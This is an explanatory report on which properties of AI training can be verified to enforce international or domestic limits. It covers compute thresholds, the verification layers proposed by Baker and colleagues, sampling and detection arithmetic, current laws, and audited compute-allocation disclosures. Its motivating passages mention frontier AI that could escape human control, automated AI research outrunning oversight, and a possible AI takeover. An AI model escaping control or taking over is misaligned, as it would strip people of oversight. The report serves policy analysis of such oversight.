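# Which Properties of AI Models and Training Runs Can Be Verified to Enforce Limits on AI Development

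## What a government would need to check about AI training

Verification, in arms control and AI policy, means checking that a party to an agreement does what it agreed to do. An agreement on AI training would limit the models that a company or state may build. The verifier is a government, an international body, or an auditor acting for either. It inspects the operator, which owns or runs the AI hardware. The limits under discussion concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These models could help people build biological weapons, or could escape human control.

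States want verification because they do not trust each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, argues that a state may refuse to restrain its own AI development if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Restraining itself alone would weaken its strategic position and might do little to reduce the danger.

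### The debate in 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatories by the next day (Nolan, 2026) and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). They feared that automated AI research would outrun human control, and wrote that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the missing tools, including technical ones, for pacing the whole frontier (text reprinted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

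Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, took up the cause in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the whole industry. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. The speed limit could be a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has so far adopted 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei concedes that voluntary steps are limited, because a single company that doesn't take them could put the public at risk. Legislation has largely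 stalled in Washington, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), though Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January.

The US and Chinese presidents met in Washington in September and parted without a binding agreement on AI (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*), though they did agree on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree*). When they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology kept under human control (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). Both held that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side has explained how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to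 keep humans in charge of military AI*). None of these reported understandings limits training. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 concerns evaluators inside companies, among other steps. Anyone designing verification today is therefore preparing for an agreement that does not yet exist, and has some freedom to choose limits that a verifier could check.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

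A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Finding good weights takes thousands of specialised chips, which sit in one or more data centres and exchange data over fast links.

The developer starts with random weights. In pretraining, the chips process text in batches. For each batch, the software predicts the next piece of text, measures the error, known as the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The loss falls as training goes on. Because all the chips are improving one shared set of weights, they have to combine their adjustments repeatedly, which produces heavy data traffic between them. The developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that a hardware failure does not wipe out weeks of work. The checkpoints, data, code and settings together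 make up a training transcript, from which someone else could in principle repeat the run.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task such as a programming problem, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the software changes the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan 2026), explains that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

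Running a model to produce outputs, without changing its weights, is called inference. Customers' questions are inference, and so are the millions of attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning. This overlap is awkward for a verifier. Most chips that run AI can also train it, so an operator who says that a building full of chips only serves customers may or may not be telling the truth. MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods treats this as a central problem for any ban on large training runs. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects powerful AI built under present conditions to kill everyone.)

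The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A workload is any job that runs on AI chips, such as training or serving a model.

### What an agreement might limit

The simplest property a government could check is the size of a training run. An agreement could set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a run needs permission or is banned.

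An agreement could also limit the share of a company's chips used for research, leaving the rest to serve customers. Companies can evidently produce this figure, since compute allocation is one of three things Anthropic has begun to report in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A verifier would have to determine whether each chip was being used for research or to serve customers, which is harder than adding up a total.

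Checking limits on data and methods requires more detail about the training run. Baker and colleagues mention a ban on certain biological sequence data, limits on weapons data in models built for military use, and required safety practices in a model's design or training code. To check any of these, a verifier has to establish what went into the run, which is among the most closely guarded information an AI company has.

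The agreement could instead limit the capability of the trained model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. One difficulty is that loss describes the model after pretraining, so a developer could keep loss constant and still gain a lot of capability from reinforcement learning.

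Amodei's waiting period would restrict how a company uses a finished model internally. A verifier would need to know what every internal copy was working on for two or three months. Records of the training run would not show this, because the work happens during inference.

### Declared work and undeclared work

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into two parts, whatever limit is being enforced. After operators confidentially declare which large groups of chips they own and what ran on them, the verifier must show that the declared work complies with the rules and that no large undeclared work exists.

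An operator that declares a training run can still break the rules, either by training a different model from the one it described or by accurately describing a forbidden run and hoping nobody notices. The verifier therefore has to confirm that the declared data and code produced the declared model, and then test whether that model and its data have the required properties.

An operator could also hide undeclared work, either by using chips in a known data centre for a run that never appears in its records or by building a secret data centre. If the verifier can rule out both, and all the declared work complies, then every large-scale use of AI chips complies. "Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and Baker and colleagues do not promise to catch anything smaller. They also point out that an operator could split a forbidden run between a hidden site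 and unrecorded hours at a known one, so that each part falls under the limit. They propose setting the limit for each check well below the overall limit, for instance at half.

This accounting tracks chips and the work they do because electricity has too many other uses to serve as well, and data and algorithms take up so little space that they are hard to find. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, also favours computing power, because large clusters of chips are easier to detect than data, governments can control who gets them, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

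Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each layer is a family of methods that, if fully developed, could cover both declared and undeclared work without the other five.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | The chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; the verifier may distrust the supplier; insecure chips may need replacing |
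| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips, then look for mismatches with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments give an estimate of the total work, which has to match the declared workloads; trusted computers repeat parts of those | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
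| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many accomplices there are, and how loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers expose a false declaration | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence through informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Third parties cannot easily confirm the findings |

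The three layers that rely on people could start soon, since they need no new technology. Operators could probably get around the three technical layers until much more research and testing is done, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. Experts who spoke to the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed widely about verification hardware that rival states could rely on. Some thought it could reach production at scale with two years of work and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it was impossible.

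### An operator who wants to cheat

A verifier has to plan for deliberate violations, which are harder to handle than honest mistakes. An operator may expect to gain from a forbidden model and train it if the chance of detection is low enough. Detection does not have to be certain to deter such an operator. Suppose an undetected violation brings a gain G, a detected one brings no gain and a penalty L, and the chance of detection is q. The operator gains on average by cheating only if (1 − q)G is larger than qL. At q = 50%, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter. At q = 20%, the penalty must exceed four times the gain, which may be impossible if the operator believes the forbidden model would bring lasting military superiority.

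The operator also chooses where to cheat. If a verifier would catch 99% of violations in known data centres but only 20% in hidden ones, a rational cheater would build a hidden one, and the system would catch it only about 20% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification scheme by its weakest part. Spending more to raise the 99% would barely improve the chance of catching such a cheater.

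Checking everything is expensive and intrusive, so verifiers often sample, as nuclear inspectors do and as Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 for large training runs. Divide an operator's declared work into many equal pieces, and suppose that a share p of them breaks the rules. If the verifier picks n pieces at random, the chance that at least one of them is a violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this comes to 95%, so 3,000 random checks that find no violations rule out a violating share above 0.1% at 95% confidence. For a share of 1%, about 300 checks are enough. The total number of pieces hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, which makes sampling attractive for an industry of this size.

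The result depends on several assumptions, and an operator will attack each of them. The operator must not be able to predict which pieces the verifier will pick. The check must also detect violations reliably. If its detection rate, the share of real violations it flags, is only one half, the verifier needs about 6,000 checks instead of 3,000. False alarms also become more likely with more checks. If a check wrongly flags permitted work once in a thousand times, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm against an honest operator. Someone then has to investigate, and an operator who is tired of false accusations may stop cooperating.

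Even a small share of an operator's computation can be enough for a sizeable training run. If the operator's chips perform 10^28 FLOP in a year, 0.1% of that is 10^25 FLOP. Sampling from declared work also cannot reveal a data centre that the operator never declared.

### Four demands on a verifiable property

These considerations suggest that any property an agreement limits must be measurable by the verifier, correlate with the danger, be hard for the operator to fake, and be checkable without exposing secrets.

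The UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques for studying the inner workings of models too weak to show an outside party whether a model has dangerous aims, which is what a government would most like to know. The Board sees better prospects for verifying the amount of compute, how an operator divides it between training and inference, where the chips are, where the training data came from, and whether a developer followed an agreed safety procedure.

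A property can be easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger. Baker and colleagues warn that even if a verifier proved beyond doubt that a training run stayed under a set number of operations, governments would still need a separate argument that staying under that limit made anyone safer. MIRI calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

How hard evidence is to fake depends on who supplies it. An operator can easily falsify a figure it reports itself. A meter reading is harder to fake if the operator cannot tamper with the meter, and harder still if a false reading would have to match several other records to go unnoticed.

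Secrecy may be the hardest of the four to satisfy, because the most informative evidence tends to be the most valuable to a competitor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic gave it access to internal data so that it could estimate how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A state that opens its data centres to a rival's inspectors would have more to lose than a company that invites an evaluator in. Baker and colleagues therefore want tests that run on hardware both sides trust and that release very little, perhaps only a pass or a fail.

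## Training compute as the quantity to limit

Computing power is easier to detect and control than data or algorithms, and it can also be counted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives this as a further reason to regulate it, since the total number of operations roughly tracks capability. Calculating that total takes a few multiplications, but deciding which operations to include is harder, and the link between the total and capability has weakened in 2026.

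### Estimating the compute of a training run

Someone who knows the size of a model and the amount of text it learned from can use a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token. A parameter is one of the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one. To make a prediction, the chips multiply each weight by an input and add the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how each weight contributed to the error takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

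This formula counts only active parameters, meaning the weights the model uses for a given token. In many large models, these are only a fraction of the total. If the example model had 2 trillion weights in total and used 400 billion for each token, an outsider who put the total into the formula would overestimate the compute fivefold. The formula also leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text the model reads at once.

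The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s perform about 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so the run of 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 6 million seconds, or 69 days.

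An inspector can count chips and time a training run without learning anything about the model. Utilisation, the share of the chips' peak performance that the run achieves, is harder to observe. A verifier who knows that 20,000 chips ran for 69 days would still have to guess their utilisation to estimate the training compute.

| Assumed utilisation | Estimated training compute |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
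| 40% | 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 50% | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100% | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |

A percentage error in utilisation produces the same percentage error in the compute estimate. The last row is a ceiling, since chips cannot exceed their peak speed, and a verifier who trusts the other figures can be sure that the run stayed below it. But if the limit were 10^26 FLOP, the ceiling would be too high to show that the run complied, even though the run used less than half the limit. Errors in several factors compound, so an operator who understates the number of chips, their speed, the utilisation and the time by 10% each produces an estimate that is 34% too low.

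A verifier with access to both kinds of figures can check one against the other. An operator who wants to hide half of a run then has to understate the model's size or the amount of training text, and also explain what the chips did for the rest of the time. Even honestly reported figures may differ. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again later, which can raise the work from six operations per weight and token to about eight. A counter on the chips would then record up to 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that the formula puts at 4.8 × 10^25, so a rule has to state which figure it limits.

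### What belongs in the total

It is harder to decide how to count reinforcement learning, because much of its computation is inference. Suppose the example model, after pretraining, writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts at various tasks. Writing them takes two operations per active weight per token, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and learning from all of them takes another 2.4 × 10^25. The total rises to 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and a rule that counted only pretraining would miss 40% of it. The omitted computation would matter a great deal for capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

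Developers also train models on synthetic data, meaning text that another model generated. Generating 5 trillion tokens with a model that has 2 trillion active parameters takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether to count this compute toward the new model's total, and whether to include compute used to generate text that the developer then threw away. If a developer buys the text from another company, it is possible that neither company has a complete record.

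In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. The new model inherits abilities that someone else paid to develop, so its own training compute can be small. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), companies that do this covertly can mimic frontier capabilities for a fraction of the time and cost, and overseas laboratories have used the method extensively to keep pace with American ones. Anthropic's early evidence is that new defences cut the data these companies harvest by 90 to 99 percent. A counting rule could add some of the stronger model's compute to the imitator's total, but the verifier would need to know where the training text came from, and a developer who obtained it through fraudulent accounts would have a strong incentive to lie.

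A limit on training compute must specify whether fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, restarts the compute count. If each round of fine-tuning started at zero, a developer could build a very large model in steps that each stayed under the limit. But if the count always included all earlier training, a small firm that adjusted a large public model for its own use would be over the limit from the start.

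Companies also try out ideas on smaller models and abandon large runs that go wrong. Developers find better methods this way, but a count attached to one model would normally exclude this computation because it did not shape the final weights. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for the whole of 2023. On the chips in the example, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest went on serving customers, but a limit on single runs still does not restrict most of a company's computation.

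Training runs also differ in numerical precision. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, and an H100's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A verifier who assumed 16-bit training when the operator used 8-bit would underestimate the total by about half. A limit in FLOP counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, although less precise operations may contribute slightly less to training. American rules count "integer or floating-point operations", so switching to integers doesn't lower a developer's count. US export controls on chips account for precision by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles, and a treaty could weight training compute in the same way.

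### Thresholds in law and in proposals

The European Union has the lowest threshold now in force. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The total includes pretraining, synthetic data generation, and fine-tuning. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. It may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission may designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it considers them dangerous.

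The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 describe both methods of estimation and accept a generous margin of error of up to 30%. If everything else in the example were exact, an operator who reported 40% utilisation could be off by 12 percentage points in either direction and stay within that margin. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be acceptable even if the true figure was slightly over the threshold. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it, generally becomes responsible for the result if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

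California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, also starts from 10^26 operations. The version that the legislature first passed explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Hochul then agreed with legislators on amendments that brought the act closer to California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since passed a frontier law.

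Lawmakers may still change these thresholds. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition burdens fairly benign models with needless rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the first year of SB 53, Ziosi (2026) includes the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state government published recommendations in November for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. Such standards would make less depend on a compute threshold. SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December, uses both compute and spending to determine which developers it covers. As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues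 (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27*, it would cap the share of compute that goes to research at developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

At the federal level, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered computing clusters with fast internal links and a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster with that peak speed would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

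MIRI researchers proposed much lower limits in a November 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and, separately, post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be allowed under supervision. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

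| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 27 | 10^25, plus $1 billion in yearly research spending | Bill |
| MIRI draft treaty | Ban above 10^24; supervision from 10^22 | Proposal |

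The example model, trained with 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would count as a systemic risk under EU law but would not meet California's definition of a frontier model. The MIRI treaty would ban training it, because it uses 48 times the compute the treaty allows.

The laws in this table require disclosure and safety measures, but none caps training, and their enforcement depends on what companies report. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the US has an independent technical way to check that reported compute is accurate or that a developer has declared all its runs. Relying on company reports may be tolerable for a domestic law backed by fines and whistleblowers, but a rival state would want stronger evidence.

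### How closely compute tracks danger

Compute became the favoured measure because of scaling laws, the finding that a model's loss falls predictably as developers train larger models on more data. The prediction assumes the training method stays the same. As methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models each year.

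In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated the speed of this improvement. Models from different years have rarely been given the same tests, so the researchers used the overlaps between tests to place models on a common scale, then estimated the compute needed to reach a given point on it. The compute needed fell about sixfold a year. If that pace continued, the example run would shrink as follows, with the same kind of chip throughout.

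| Years later | Compute for the same capability | Chips needed for a 69-day run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 20,000 |
| 1 | 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 3,300 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 560 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 90 |

Within two years, the example run would be smaller than the smallest run Baker and colleagues claim could be detected, and by the third year its hardware would fit in a large room.

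Small clusters may not gain this much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that the largest improvements between 2012 and 2023 saved a great deal of compute in large training runs but far less in small ones. If this is still true, the sixfold figure describes what the leading companies can do with large clusters and overstates how quickly a hidden group with 90 chips would catch up. However, the findings concern older methods, and such a group could also use distillation to catch up.

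In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. He also said that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in capability, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Such overestimates affect research as well as law. Outsiders who overestimate the compute of recent models will underestimate how efficient training has become, so efficiency may be improving faster than estimated in studies based on public figures.

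The disclosure alarmed some supporters of international limits. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, called it really bad news for frameworks that rely on verifying compute. One such framework, Plan A, assumed that developers could safely publish better algorithms because governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which leaves little room for uncounted compute in post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" is compatible with the largest Claude models having used more than 10^26 operations, which seems right. The statement still shows that a threshold of 10^26, which was above every known model in 2023, now misses many models at or near the frontier, though it doesn't show that the very best models take little compute to train.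 SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety report when they release a frontier model, but a model below 10^26 does not count as one.

OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on unseen text, expressed as log-perplexity (lower is better). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. Scaling laws predict that the decline should slow, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the one before.

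Better algorithms, a sudden increase in compute, or both could explain the break. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong post, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing capacity that was already waiting. If so, the steep line may flatten again. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, because they don't include the compute used to train each model. One METR employee, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks a limit based on perplexity would be much better than one based on compute alone, because efficiency gains appear to account for a very large part of the acceleration. Such a limit would apply to a capability of the model, so a verifier would have to test the model.

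The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A model can do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts, so its abilities depend partly on how much compute its user uses after training. With enough inference, a model that stayed under a training threshold could do things that the threshold was supposed to prevent. The cost of inference offers some protection. The example model uses 8 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes, so a million tokens of reasoning on each of 10 million problems would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of its original training compute. A state could afford that for a weapons programme, but most criminals could not. Ord also points out that developers can use expensive inference during training, by having one model produce answers with a lot of compute and then training the next model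 to give them quickly. A training limit that counts synthetic data and reinforcement learning would cover inference used this way, but no training limit would cover the inference that users run after training.

### Filters, falling thresholds and hardware caps

Defenders of compute limits accept much of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend using compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then using other tests to determine what the developer must do. Unlike a capability test, this filter can be applied before a training run starts, because the developer already knows roughly how much compute the run will use. It also spares most developers from dealing with the regulator. The EU's system works this way, with exceptions for models above the threshold that don't need closer scrutiny and models below it that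 do.

The argument is stronger for domestic law than for a treaty. A regulator that learns of a dangerous model under the threshold can designate it or change the rule. Under an agreement between rivals, a run below the threshold may get no inspection, and the other side may never hear of the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024) still chose to study a compute threshold in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They would prefer an agreement requiring developers to show that each system was safe, but AI safety was too poorly understood for them to say how anyone would verify it. They call the size of a pretraining run "sometimes" a proxy for risk, and expect that agreements may later have to cover post-training and inference.

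Another reply is that the threshold can be lowered as algorithms improve. At present there is also pressure to raise it. The compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, and Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26. The two proposals serve different purposes. A law meant to cover the few most advanced developers has to raise its threshold as their training runs grow, whereas a treaty meant to keep a particular capability out of reach has to lower its threshold as that capability takes less compute to produce. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold but contains no formula for doing so, so each change has to be debated separately.

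A falling threshold eventually becomes too low to enforce. If the MIRI treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP fell sixfold every year, it would reach 1.3 × 10^20 after five years, and a single H100 can do that much work in four days. No inspectorate could watch every such chip. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, which slows the decline but is much harder to verify. A ban on large runs might itself slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work at scale, but nobody knows by how much.

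The last reply is to limit the hardware. A cluster of 16 H100s running continuously at full speed would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and about five years at 40% utilisation. The verifier doesn't need to know the utilisation, or to decide whether synthetic data and discarded runs count, because the chips could not do that much computation in under two years. A cap on hardware also limits experiments and inference, which a cap on single runs does not. Better algorithms weaken it, as they weaken any compute limit, and operators might link several small clusters over the internet. Scher and Thiergart worry that groups of as few as 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

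Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a limit on chips would restrain the leading companies even if a limit on each run did not. But at large sites, the number of chips sets far too loose a ceiling on training compute. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, about 3,000 times the MIRI limit, and its owner may want the chips only to serve customers. Unless the agreement closes such sites, the verifier has to find out what the chips were used for.

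## Company records of compute use, checked by auditors

An operator already holds much of the evidence of how its chips were used. Its scheduling software assigns jobs to chips, and its billing system counts the tokens each customer uses. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes turning such records into regular reports that outside auditors verify. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it down. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI research short of switching off the chips needs these reports, because an operator can evade nearly every rule by doing the forbidden work on chips the auditors cannot see.

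### What the company would log

A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) set out the method in detail in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. The company keeps a database with an entry for every workload. Each entry lists the type of chip, the time, and the chip-hours used (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran). The other details depend on the kind of work.

| Workload | What the entry also contains |
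| --- | --- |
| Research and development | Who owns the job; code and datasets; links to the jobs and AI agents it started, and to the agent that started it |
| Inference for customers | Customer account; model; number of tokens; transcript, with exceptions; whether the output feeds into training |
| Inference inside the company | Account; model; number of tokens; transcript, with exceptions; whether the output feeds into training; links to research jobs it launched |
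| Monitoring | Who owns the job; model; number of tokens; transcript, with exceptions; which workload it monitors |

The records link each job to the request that led to it, because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. If a researcher asks an agent to improve a training method and the agent launches 40 experiments, an auditor can trace all 40 back to the request. The company does not keep text from customers whose contracts forbid it. For these customers, the auditor can see an account and a number of tokens, but not what the model was doing.

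The entries must also add up to the total chip-hours available. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks, and it must record any that no workload used as idle. Idle time includes spare chips, breakdowns and new racks that have not started work, and makes up 7% of the total in Dean and Larsen's example. On 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, that 7% would be enough for a run of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP every two weeks. An auditor therefore needs some physical check, such as power readings, that the chips recorded as idle were idle.

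### From the log to a public disclosure

Next, the company converts its different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. The conversion ratio can change the result considerably. Suppose a company does its research on 50,000 older chips and serves customers with 50,000 newer ones. If a newer chip counts as two older ones, research takes 33% of the compute. If it counts as three, perhaps because the company compares memory speed instead of arithmetic speed, research takes 25%. Lifland and colleagues criticize SB 27, the California bill that would cap research compute, for letting each developer choose how to measure compute. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their conversion ratios.

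The company then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the workloads into categories, and adds up the chip-hours in each. Dean and Larsen give an example of these totals and show how they might look after the company moved compute away from capabilities research, the work that makes models more capable.

| Use of compute | Without a cap | After reallocation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers, output not used for training | 19% | 51% |
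| Serving customers, output later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Output that later trains a model also counts as capabilities compute, so the capabilities total falls from 66% to 20%.

The company would publish these shares perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects it had classed as not advancing capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of the compute in that class were mislabelled, 30 draws would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. But if readers of a short description recognise only one mislabelled project in ten, the chance of a detection falls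 to 26% per disclosure. Repeated disclosures would raise the chance of catching a company that kept cheating in the same way.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute use through a channel where false statements can be punished. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial disclosures or a dedicated law. Executives might still lie, and staff might conspire without their knowledge. Dean and Larsen expect liability to help against staff conspiracies, since a chief executive who could be punished for a false figure would want to check it before signing.

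### What a cap on research would do

For a company with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, cutting capabilities research from 66% to 20% of compute would reduce it from 66,000 chips to 20,000. Because the cap is a percentage, the permitted amount grows with the company's stock of chips. If that stock doubled every year, the company could again use 66,000 chips for capabilities research after about 21 months. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on a company's total research compute. If that cap were a fixed amount, it would not rise as the company added chips. However, a fixed amount is harder to verify from published percentages, because the auditor also has to establish how many chips the company has.

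In the version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* on their project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly building better AI systems) by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

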